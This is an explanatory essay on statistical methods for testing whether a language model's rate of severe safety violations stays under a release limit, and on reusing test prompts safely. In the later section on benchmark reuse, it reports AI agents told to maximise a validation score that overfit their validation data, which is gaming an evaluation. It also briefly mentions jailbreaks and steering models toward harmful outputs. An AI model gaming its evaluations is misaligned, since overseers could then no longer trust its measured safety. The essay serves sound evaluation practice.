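Suppose the team believes that nearly all severe violations come from a tenth of its traffic, such as requests about weapons or drugs, and that it can recognise these requests before running the model. It can then use stratified sampling, which means drawing a separate random sample from each part of the traffic and weighting the results by each part's share. If 1,000 responses to risky requests contain no severe violations, the upper bound on the rate for those requests is 0.30%. Because they are a tenth of traffic, they add at most about 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate.

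The other 90% of requests, the ordinary ones, still need their own evidence. A model could behave perfectly on risky requests, commit severe violations on 0.111% of ordinary ones, and be exactly at C's limit. Ruling this out takes 2,695 clean responses to ordinary requests. With the 1,000 risky ones, that makes 3,695 prompts, compared with 2,995 in a simple random sample. Oversampling risky requests therefore raises the minimum number of prompts needed to pass, unless the team already knows a lot about ordinary requests. If records of earlier models convinced the team that ordinary requests add no more than 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, 373 clean responses to risky requests would be enough. But the conclusion would then depend mainly on the assumption that the candidate behaves like earlier models.

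Oversampling is more useful when the team expects some failures and wants to estimate their rate precisely. The most precise division of a fixed number of prompts is called Neyman allocation:

prompts from a stratum ∝ share of traffic × standard deviation of the results in it

For a failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose the candidate's overall rate is half of C's limit and 90% of its severe violations come from the risky tenth. The rates are then 0.45% for risky requests and 0.0056% for the rest, and Neyman allocation gives each stratum about half the prompts. To get the same standard error as a simple random sample, the team needs 64% fewer prompts.

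In a shared dataset, this reduces statistical power for the other criteria. If serious violations are equally common in both strata, 3,000 prompts divided evenly measure their rate about as precisely as roughly 1,830 random ones. That is slightly too few for 80% power on criterion B. Dobi and colleagues manage the same trade-off at Pinterest, where one daily sample serves many measurements. A post's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from another model, but is never zero. They increase the influence of the risk score only while the effective sample size stays above a set minimum. The hypothetical team could instead keep its 3,000 random prompts for A and B and add the risky prompts for C.

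### Results of stratified and adaptive sampling

On ordinary benchmarks, where failures are common, the savings are modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model's uncertainty to sort questions into five strata and decide how many to label in each. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average. Giving each question its own selection probability and weight did no better than uniform sampling. Some questions that were hard for the larger model looked easy from the smaller model's uncertainty, so they were unlikely to be selected and received very large weights when they were.

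Studies of human grading report similar or smaller gains. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a saving of up to 12.9% when an automated grader is accurate in one stratum and poor in another. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that using automatic scores to divide the work cut the squared error by 3% with one grader and 7% with another on the same dataset. It also reports that the same principle can make estimates worse.

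The gains can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in several school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The paper's method learns which values cause failures, samples them more often and reweights the results. At best, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

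This result doesn't carry over easily to criterion C. The method adjusts its sampling based only on the failures it finds, so a round without any changes nothing. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. User requests also have no short list of values to vary, so the team would have to find its own way to describe what makes a request risky.

Adaptive sampling, which adjusts the allocation as results come in, has a related weakness. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) estimated how often a classifier mislabelled online comments, which they divided into five groups by the classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, a simple rule that always sampled the group with the largest estimated benefit had 34 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, while equal allocation had 1.2 times. A group with no errors among its first few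 labels has an estimated variance of zero, so the simple rule stops sampling it. With severe violations, nearly every group would start with none among its first few labels.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier proof that an allocation estimated from a small pilot can be less efficient than a balanced one. Morikawa and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing for uncertainty in each variance, and their results stayed within about 8% of the ideal. They also recommend a minimum number of items for every stratum.

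A sampling method that finds many failures may still estimate their rate badly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling methods on a small language model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. With 200 tests, one stratified method found 70 to 79 failures, compared with 16 to 23 for random sampling, but its estimates of the model's accuracy were worse. Finding failures is the right aim for a team that wants to repair its model, but to test whether the failure rate is within a limit, the team has to know how likely each item was to enter the sample.

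### Testing in stages

The team can save prompts by stopping early when the result is clear, but it needs a test designed for repeated looks at the data. One such test, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. For criterion C, the team compares a rate of 0.05%, half the limit, with a rate of 0.1%. Each clean response slightly raises the plausibility of the lower rate relative to the higher one, by a factor of 0.9995 / 0.999, and each severe violation halves it.

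The team passes the candidate once the lower rate explains the results 20 times as well as the limit does, and fails it if the lower rate explains them only a fifth as well. A model at the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the ratio of 20, however often the team looks. The rule for k severe violations works out as follows:

- **Pass** when the number of graded responses reaches 5,987 + 1,386k.
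- **Fail** if the k-th severe violation comes within the first 1,386k − 3,216 responses.

A candidate with no severe violations passes after 5,987 responses, and one with two severe violations passes after about 8,760. A candidate fails if it has three severe violations in the first 942 responses. The averages below assume that the team can collect as many prompts as the test requires.

| True rate of severe violations | Chance of passing | Average number of prompts |
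|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99.7% | 8,200 |
| 0.05% | 85% | 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 4.2% | 8,500 |
| 0.2% | under 0.1% | 2,100 |

For the candidate at half the limit, this is about a quarter fewer prompts than the 19,439 in the fixed test, with slightly higher power. The reduction is larger for candidates that are clearly good or clearly bad.

In return, the smallest number of clean responses that can pass rises from 2,995 to 5,987. A team that can't collect more than 3,000 prompts could only use this test to fail a candidate. Some tests will run well past 20,000 prompts. The team can set a maximum and fail any candidate that hasn't passed by then, which lowers the power but can't increase the risk of a false release. It should test A and B on a fixed number of responses, such as the first 5,000, because their ordinary tests don't allow for a stopping point that depends on the results.

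The order of the prompts has to be random. If the short, easy requests came first, the candidate could pass before it reached the hard ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes Bayesian stopping rules for evaluations, warns that the decision to stop can be invalid if items are chosen in response to earlier results or if the model changes during the test.

The choice of sequential method matters a lot at low limits. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rule that also stays valid at any stopping time, but its confidence bound doesn't get narrower when failures are rare. At a limit of 0.1% and the 5% level, passing would take about 3.4 million clean responses. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines stratification with early stopping for ordinary software. Its method calculates a bound for each region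 of possible inputs, then adds the bounds to get an interval that is valid whenever testing stops.

### Using severity grades

Recording only whether each response is a severe violation discards some of what the graders know. Suppose they find four serious violations in the 3,000 responses, none of them severe. The upper bound on the rate of serious violations is then 0.30%. Suppose also that a tenth of earlier models' serious violations were severe. If the same proportion holds for the candidate, its severe violation rate is below about 0.03%, well within criterion C.

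This conclusion fails if more than about a third of the candidate's serious violations are severe. The candidate's own results can't rule that out, because none of its four serious violations was severe, which is compatible with a proportion of up to 53%. The team would be relying on earlier models for this proportion, and a change in safety training could easily reduce mild violations more than severe ones.

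### Estimating the probability of failure for each prompt

One safe response to a prompt doesn't mean that the model would always respond safely to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when sampled once per request, and 74% harmfully at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

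Knowing each prompt's probability of producing a severe violation can make the estimate of the overall rate much more precise. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a severe violation 0.5% of the time and the others never do, so the overall rate is 0.05%. With one graded response to each of 3,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.041 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself. If the team knew every prompt's probability exactly, the standard error would be 0.003 points. Like repeated sampling, this doesn't help if all the failures come from a few prompts that always fail.

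Angell and colleagues estimate the probabilities by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then weight each harmful response by

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

A failing response that the altered model is 100 times as likely to give as the original model counts as a hundredth of a failure. Estimates made this way matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has, and any mistakes the automated grader makes carry over into the estimates.

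The result for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The team testing a model for release therefore still needs a broad sample of prompts.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't find

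Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a much larger deployment. They convert each prompt's failure probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, once scores are high enough. Researchers have fit this line to the ten highest scores and extended it, which lets them use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 100,000.

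The main experiments used requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts of the value for the most dangerous of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

These forecasts could help the team decide where to look for failures, but they can't replace a test of criterion C. C limits the average rate, whereas the 86% figure is for the single most dangerous prompt. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment, which is closer to what C measures. Those forecasts, when made from 1,000 prompts, were typically off by a factor of about 20, which could make a true rate of 0.2% look like 0.01%. The method also gives no confidence interval.

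Extrapolation can miss a kind of failure that is absent from the sample. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a jailbreak that always works. These requests alone would put the severe violation rate at C's limit, but a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The extrapolation would then reflect only the model's other failures. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt.

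Angell and colleagues used a similar forecast for reworded requests. They took a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings, used it to forecast the highest risks among the rest, and found that the forecasts agreed well with the observed risks. But each request had 25 rewordings, so for most of the remaining prompts, the 30% sample probably included other rewordings of the same request. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method can forecast failures on new kinds of request.

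Importance sampling has the same weakness. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can become unstable or collapse towards zero if the altered model seldom produces one kind of failure, even when it fails often in other ways. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that where coverage was poorest, importance-sampling estimates were far below the true count, or far above it when one rare failure happened to appear.

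*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using models of one, two and four layers. Some methods often returned zero, and another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how much worse it was to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. For a release decision, overestimating is safer.

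*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models to make Jones and colleagues' forecasts more accurate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes concentrating computation on partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure, but describes the analysis of rare events in language models as still at an early stage. For now, the team should report such estimates alongside the test of C.

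### Combining rare failures or demoting the criterion

Drug trials often have too few deaths to test a drug's effect on mortality. The FDA advises that an outcome like this should generally be secondary, tested only if the drug succeeds on the primary outcome. The trial can also include deaths in a composite outcome, such as "heart attack, stroke or death", which has more events and therefore gives the test more power.

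Criterion B is already a composite of severe and other serious violations, so the team could drop C, rely on B and report the number of severe violations as supporting information. With 3,000 prompts, this would raise the chance of releasing a candidate whose true violation rates are half the limits from about 22% to 92%.

But a composite can improve while its most serious component gets worse. The table compares the previous model with a candidate that has fewer serious violations overall.

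| | Previous model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious but not severe | 0.48% | 0.10% |
| Severe | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| All serious violations (criterion B) | 0.50% | 0.30% |

The composite falls by 40% even though severe violations have become ten times as common, and the candidate passes B on 3,000 prompts more than 99.9% of the time. FDA warns of this danger and recommends composites whose parts are reasonably similar in importance. Severe and milder violations don't meet that condition.

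Giving severe violations more weight would reveal the problem but bring back the shortage of data. Consider a good candidate with true rates of 0.2% for B and 0.02% for C. If each severe violation counted as ten ordinary serious ones, severe violations would account for about 92% of the variance in the candidate's score, so the precision of the composite would again depend on a handful of rare events.

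A team should report every component of whichever composite it uses. FDA adds that counting only each patient's first event can hide later ones. In a trial of a kidney drug, 52% of first events were a doubling of blood creatinine (a sign of declining kidney function), 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A patient who died after a doubling of creatinine isn't counted among those deaths. A team that grades conversations should likewise record the most severe violation in each, not the first.

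Demotion also has a different effect in a drug trial. A drug that succeeds on its primary outcome can be approved without a proven effect on mortality, though the company can't claim one. If the hypothetical team demotes C, it no longer requires evidence that severe violations are rare. That may be defensible if B's limit is strict enough that the rate of severe violations would be acceptable even if every serious violation were severe. Here that rate could be as high as 1%, ten times what C allows.

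### Using data from earlier models

A Bayesian analysis can add results from earlier models to the candidate's own. Suppose the previous model committed five severe violations in 20,000 responses. The candidate is a different model, so the team counts each old response as a fifth of a new one, which gives one violation in 4,000 responses. It then tests the candidate on 1,000 prompts and finds no severe violations. With a uniform prior, which treats all violation rates as equally likely, the combined results give a 95% probability that the candidate's rate is below 0.095%, so the candidate meets criterion C by this standard.

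The conclusion depends heavily on the weight. If each old response counts as a tenth of a new one, the upper limit rises to 0.13% and the candidate fails. The right weight can't be calculated from 1,000 clean responses, because it depends on how similar the two models are.

The 5% limit on false releases no longer applies either. Under the more generous weight, the candidate passes if it produces no severe violations in 1,000 responses. A model exactly at C's limit produces none 37% of the time. A team that uses earlier data should calculate this risk beforehand and state it in its plan, along with the prior and the weight. The FDA asks companies that want to use Bayesian methods to discuss them with the agency early.

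Data from earlier versions are most convincing when the change to the model is small and unrelated to safety, such as a faster way of running it. New safety training makes those data least convincing, just when the team most needs to know whether the rate has changed.

### Releasing on weaker evidence

If none of these remedies is enough, the team can still release the candidate, but it should record that the candidate did not pass criterion C. For example, if the team finds one severe violation in 3,000 responses, the record should say that the true rate could be as high as 0.16%, above the limit of 0.1%. It should also name the people who decided to release the model anyway and give their reasons. The best reason would be good evidence that the model already in use is worse.

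A limited release reduces the harm if the decision is wrong. At 10,000 responses a day, a rate of 0.16% would mean about 16 severe violations a day, compared with 1,600 at a million responses a day. The team can also grade a random sample of live responses, after removing personal data. Grading 500 a day would give it another 16,439 responses in about 33 days, enough for a separate test with its own plan. Early users may send different requests from later ones, so the result would apply only to traffic like theirs. A limited release suits failures that the team can detect and correct, but it is much harder to justify if a single failure could do irreversible damage.

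User complaints are a poor substitute for graded samples. At Pinterest, the measured share of views going to harmful content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues alert a staff member when the weekly change in this share exceeds a threshold set for each policy. They then regrade the same posts and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting that the change is real. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among recent prompts, which could warn a developer before the first actual failure.

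The team must not raise the limit after seeing the results and then report a pass. As with a non-inferiority margin, it could always find a limit that the results satisfy, such as 0.2% after one severe violation or 0.3% after two, so a pass would provide no evidence.

Smaller concessions also increase the risk. On 3,000 prompts, a model exactly at the original limit has no severe violations 5% of the time. If the team would excuse one violation, perhaps because the prompt was unusual, the model passes 20% of the time. If the team would excuse two, the model passes 42% of the time. The risk also rises if the team reclassifies a severe violation as merely serious once it knows the release depends on it. None of these decisions changes the evidence in the 3,000 responses, and the upper bound of 0.16% is still valid. The team can use that bound to support an open exception to criterion C, but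 it can no longer claim that its procedure had at most a 5% chance of releasing a model that violates C.

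## Reusing the dataset after a failed test or for a new model

Suppose the graders find one severe violation in 3,000 responses, so the candidate fails criterion C. The engineers repair the model, and the team wants to run the repaired version on the same 3,000 prompts. The strength of the evidence from a second run depends on how many candidates the team has tried and on what the engineers learned from the first result.

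According to FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, medical device companies also want to reuse test data whenever they update a device, because good data are hard and expensive to collect. FDA warns that reuse can lead a model to overfit to the test data. The model then fits accidental features of those particular cases, and its measured performance is better than its real performance.

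### Several candidates instead of several criteria

The team can run the tests for A, B and C each at the full 5% level because one fixed candidate has to pass them all. If the team tries several candidates and releases whichever passes, every extra candidate adds another chance for a bad model to pass by luck.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often repeated testing releases a harmful update. They simulated updates that each lost 0.0205, more than the tolerated 0.02, so releasing any of them was a mistake. Each update had 2,048 observations. When the developer tested 100 updates at the 5% level and released any that passed, at least one harmful update was released in 97.5% of trials. That implies a chance of about 3.6% for each update, at which testing 20 updates would lead to a harmful release about half the time. When the developer divided the 5% by the number of candidates, the share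 of trials with a harmful release fell to 3.0%.

The simulated updates passed or failed independently. Successive versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so a real developer probably faces less danger. But a developer rarely knows how similar its versions are, and dividing the significance level works no matter how strongly their results are related.

The developer can also compare many versions on separate development data, choose one, and test only that one on the release prompts. The release test can then use the full 5% significance level, no matter how many versions the developer compared. This is the best option when the developer has enough development data to choose well.

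### How soon criterion C runs out

If the team expects to test more than one candidate on the same prompts, it can divide the 5% equally among the planned attempts. The table shows how this affects the power for criteria B and C when a candidate's true rates are half the limits. The power for A stays above 99.9% in every row.

| Planned attempts | Level for each | Power for B, 3,000 prompts | Power for C, 3,000 prompts | Fewest clean responses that pass C | Prompts for 80% power on C |
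|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 92% | 22% | 2,995 | 19,439 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 88% | 0% | 3,688 | about 24,700 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 66% | 0% | 5,296 | about 35,900 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 36% | 0% | 7,598 | about 54,000 |

A set of 3,000 prompts therefore serves criterion C exactly once. The same set could serve B for several attempts and A for hundreds.

The number of prompts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of planned attempts, so a set that can test C a hundred times is less than three times as large as one that can test it once. The team still has to run and grade every response again for each candidate, and it has to choose the number of attempts before the first one. If it uses the full 5% allowed chance of a false release on a candidate that fails, testing the next one at 5% as well raises the chance across both attempts to as much as 10%.

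### Repairing a failed candidate and running it again

Dividing the level isn't enough if the engineers have read the prompts that the model failed. Suppose a candidate's true severe violation rate is 0.2%, twice the limit, and it commits six severe violations on the 3,000 prompts. The engineers then train it to refuse those six requests. If the training affects only those prompts and close copies of them, the model's true rate is still about 0.2%, but it commits no severe violations on the old prompts and appears to pass criterion C. On 3,000 new prompts, it would have a 0.25% chance of passing.

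Leaving out the six repaired prompts doesn't solve this, because the old version committed no severe violations on the other 2,994, and a narrowly repaired model will behave the same way on them.

The repair may have worked much more broadly than this, but a rerun on the old prompts would give a clean result either way. New prompts can distinguish a broad repair from a narrow one. If the repair has cut the true rate to 0.02%, the model has a 55% chance of passing on 3,000 new prompts and about an 87% chance on 6,294. If the rate is still 0.2%, the model will almost certainly fail.

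The rerun is still worth doing before the team uses any new prompts, because it may show that the repair didn't work or that it caused new violations. Either is a good reason to stop. The team can also test the model on reworded versions of the failed requests. If it handles 59 independent rewordings without a violation, its failure rate on such rewordings is probably below 5%, which suggests that it has learned more than the exact wording. The team can use these checks to reject a repaired model, but it needs new prompts to show that the model meets criterion C.

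Zhang and colleagues treat a repair as the start of a new attempt, which needs either new data or a sequential plan fixed in advance. The new prompts must be randomly sampled from the same traffic as the old ones, not built around the failed requests. The engineers must finish the repair before they see any of the new prompts.

Testing each repaired version on new prompts still gives a bad model repeated chances to pass. If a team tests ten versions at the 5% level, each on a new set, and every version is just at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. A team that intends to continue until a version passes should treat all the attempts as one release decision and divide the 5% among them.

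If a team reruns the unchanged model instead, the violation in the first run still counts, because the model did produce it. Responses vary from run to run, and if violations occur at random in this way, a model at C's limit has a 9.7% chance of at least one clean run in two.

### Reporting only a pass or a fail

The team can reuse its prompts more safely if the engineers never see them. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that researchers set aside part of their data and learn only whether each hypothesis they test on it passed, not the score or the p-value. They may explore the rest of their data freely.

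With this restriction, dividing the significance level limits the risk of a wrong pass even if the engineers design each candidate in response to earlier failures. Suppose they make at most ten attempts and stop at the first pass. Before each attempt, they have learned from the release prompts only that all previous candidates failed. They could therefore have listed all ten candidates in advance, using only their development data and assuming a failure each time. Each candidate has at most a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, so the total risk across the ten is at most 5%.

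The price rises if testing continues after a pass, because the engineers' next candidate may then depend on which attempts succeeded. Nakkiran and Błasiok prove that for up to s attempts, stopping after k passes, the chance of any false pass is at most

sᵏ × p

where p is the significance level of each test. For ten attempts and two passes, the team would have to test at 0.05%, and criterion C would need 7,598 clean responses instead of 5,296.

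Nakkiran and Błasiok also explain why releasing scores is so much more dangerous. In their example, a researcher learns how strongly each of many features correlates with an outcome in the test data, although none has any real connection to it. The researcher then adds the features together, reversing the sign of any with a negative correlation. With 400 items and 100 features, the individual correlations are only about 0.04 in size, but the combination has a correlation of about 0.4 on the same data and would have none on new data.

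Testers leak more information if they report which of criteria A, B and C a candidate failed than if they report only that it failed. There are then seven possible kinds of failure instead of one, and the engineers can respond differently to each. Over ten attempts, that allows about 47 million sequences of results and candidates. A guarantee that covers all of them requires 20,653 clean responses for criterion C, about four times as many as with a bare "fail". Few engineers would use the information so thoroughly, but the calculation is a good reason to report as little as possible.

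When a model commits a severe violation, such as giving someone usable instructions for a weapon, the engineers need to know, and a team could hardly justify withholding the response to protect a dataset. Pass-or-fail reporting is therefore much easier to maintain for A and B than for C, where the team should expect to use up its prompts whenever a candidate fails.

### Testing candidates in a fixed order

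The developer can also test each of several candidates at the full 5% level, instead of dividing the level among them, if it fixes the candidates and their order before seeing any release results and stops at the first failure. It may release any candidate that passed before then. It can release a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that this method kept the false-release rate within its limit even with 100 harmful candidates.

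The hypothetical team could use this to choose between three versions of its model, ordered from the most cautious to the most willing to answer difficult requests. The team tests the most cautious version first, moves on to the next only if that one passes, and releases the last version that passed. All three tests can use the same 3,000 prompts.

The disadvantage is that the team must stop testing at the first failure. If the most cautious version has half the rate of severe violations that C allows, it passes only 22% of the time, and the other 78% of the time the team can't test the remaining versions. The method also doesn't cover repairs made after a failed test, because the engineers must finish every candidate before the first test.

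### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, allow researchers to learn more than a pass or a fail. Their method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on a separate test set, the holdout. It works as follows:

1. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, the researcher receives the training average. This reveals only that the two are close.
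2. If they differ by more, the researcher receives the holdout average with random noise added, and the method deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, the method stops answering.

The method also adds noise to the threshold, so the researcher can't work out the exact holdout average by testing slightly different models. As long as few models overfit to the training data, the number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout.

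The guarantee requires far too much data for a strict release criterion. For ten questions and a budget of one, the published formula requires about 16 million items to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every answer is within 2.5 percentage points of the truth, which is half of criterion A's limit. Reducing the error to 0.05 points, half of criterion C's limit, would require about 41 billion items. The formula is cautious and a smaller set might often work, but it would not provide the guarantee that was the reason for using the method.

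The FDA reports a test of Thresholdout on models that researchers repeatedly retrained and checked against one small dataset. With ordinary reuse, measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain. The team cannot accept that added uncertainty on criterion C, where a single violation in 3,000 responses decides the result.

### Successive updates to a released model

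The methods so far are mostly for finding one good model, but a developer that releases updates regularly wants many to pass. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for this, designed with medical algorithms in mind. The developer learns only whether each update was approved, so 15 updates have 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible combinations of an update and the approvals and rejections before it. If 5% were divided equally among these combinations, criterion C would need 13,387 clean responses.

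Feng and colleagues reduce this loss of power by recycling the significance level. When an update passes its test, that test's share of the level moves to later tests. They also developed two versions that account for how similar successive updates are. In one, the developer describes in advance how they would update the model if they ignored the test results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the more power the tests have.

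Their first simulation shows the danger of reusing a dataset without correction. The original model was already the best possible, and the developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, testing each at the 10% level. At least one inferior change was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures all kept the chance of approving an inferior change within the intended 10%.

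In a second simulation, the developer tested up to 15 updates on 800 cases, and most of the updates were real improvements. Dividing the significance level equally led to about two approvals on average. Recycling raised the average to 4.5, and the versions that also used the similarity between updates raised it to 5 and 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the most powerful version and 0.75 with equal division. Feng and colleagues found the same ranking, with smaller differences, when they updated a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care. In that test, each update had to improve the AUC and keep the average predicted risk close to the actual rate.

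Recycling the significance level doesn't help the hypothetical team after a failed update, because an update's share of the level can be reused only if that update passes.

Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea on a much longer search. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and every round used the same evaluation set. Their method, REUSE, reports only which change it accepted, if any, and divides the error budget among all possible histories of decisions. The table shows the results over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples.

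| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False improvements accepted in all runs | True gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best observed gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Test each change at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE did better than the equal division largely because it gives early rounds a bigger share of the error budget, and the largest improvements usually come early. The experiment is weaker evidence that developers need protection against adaptation, because the equal division has no such protection and also accepted no false improvements.

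The same distinction matters when the hypothetical team tests next year's model on this year's prompts. Suppose the current model passed because the 3,000 prompts happened to contain none of the requests that make it fail. A successor with the same weakness will probably pass for the same reason, so its result adds little to the team's existing evidence.

Comparing each release with the previous model can also let small losses add up. If each release is allowed to lose up to one percentage point, ten releases that each lose 0.9 points leave the model nine points worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model or limiting the total loss. Criteria A, B and C don't have this problem because their limits are fixed.

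### How much benchmark reuse has distorted results

Researchers have reused public benchmarks for years with far less care than these methods require, and the results have held up surprisingly well. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two large checks. When researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, a heavily used image recognition benchmark, the models' ranking stayed highly consistent. In Kaggle competitions, public leaderboard rankings were a good guide to rankings on private data, even with thousands of teams competing.

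Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, compared choosing a model's settings on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and tried 30 combinations of settings in each run. Using the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed.

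Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, then summarised each successful approach in a few dozen tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agents largely matched the original performance. A description that short can't contain much information about individual test items, so the approach can't depend on them much. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

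But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints had a validation result more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. These gains disappeared when new agents worked from the short summaries.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) question whether the reassuring evidence extends to benchmarks with several criteria. A developer who sees a single score mostly learns when a model beats the record, but with several criteria, many more models can be the best at something, and each new result reveals more about the test set. They prove that the number of items needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a ceiling proportional to the square root of the number of submissions.

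Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of systems that chose at random which of two models should answer each question, then combined the choices that had scored well. When the attacker saw results for each task, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on unseen ones in 95.2% of trials on average. When the attacker saw only a single overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

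There is good evidence that reusing a dataset does little harm to rankings, but the evidence is much weaker for limits like the hypothetical team's. If every model's score is inflated by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same, but a release criterion depends on the actual rate. Fregonara and colleagues note that accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11–14% lower than on the old ones. Researchers attribute most of that drop to differences between the images, not to overfitting, but a model that had barely met an accuracy limit on the old images would have missed it on the new ones. Inflating a score by half a percentage point hardly matters on most leaderboards, but it is five times criterion C's limit.

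Repairing individual failures also fits the model to the test items more closely than choosing general settings does. A learning rate takes only a few digits to specify, so it carries little information about any test item. Training a model to refuse six particular requests fits it to those items directly, which is much closer to what the agents that exploited their validation data did. Such repairs would distort the test of C even if years of ordinary tuning had not.

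### Access, records and retirement

The people who build the model should not control the release prompts. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could hold the test data and tell researchers only whether a finding passed, and a separate evaluation group could do the same for a developer. Software should enforce the separation, and if engineers use AI agents, it should restrict the agents' access too. In their main experiments, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of their agents' workspace, so the agents could use them only through a program that returned a score or a single yes-or-no answer.

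Some teams will want to use the same items both to choose a model and to report its score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for this that repeatedly splits the items into a scoring set and a held-out set. Zhang and colleagues recommend using separate data to describe a released model's performance, so that nobody needs to open the release set to write a report.

The evaluation group should log every use of the release prompts, including failed tests. Each entry should give the date, the exact model version, the criteria tested, the significance level used, what the group reported and to whom, and who read any prompts or responses. Without the failed tests, a later reader can't tell how many attempts came before a pass.

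The team can also use the log to decide when to retire prompts. It should remove a prompt from the release set as soon as the prompt enters training data or is read by someone who can influence the model. If the engineers have studied the failures in detail, the team should retire the whole set, because the remaining prompts are the ones the model is known to handle.

A set can also become unusable without anyone reading it, because each attempt uses up part of the significance level. The team should therefore choose a minimum power for each criterion and plan no more attempts than that minimum allows. For a candidate at half of C's limit, a set of 19,439 prompts has 82% power if the team plans one attempt, 62% for each of three, and 37% for each of ten. With a minimum of 60%, the team would retire the set for C after three attempts but could keep using it for A and B long after that.

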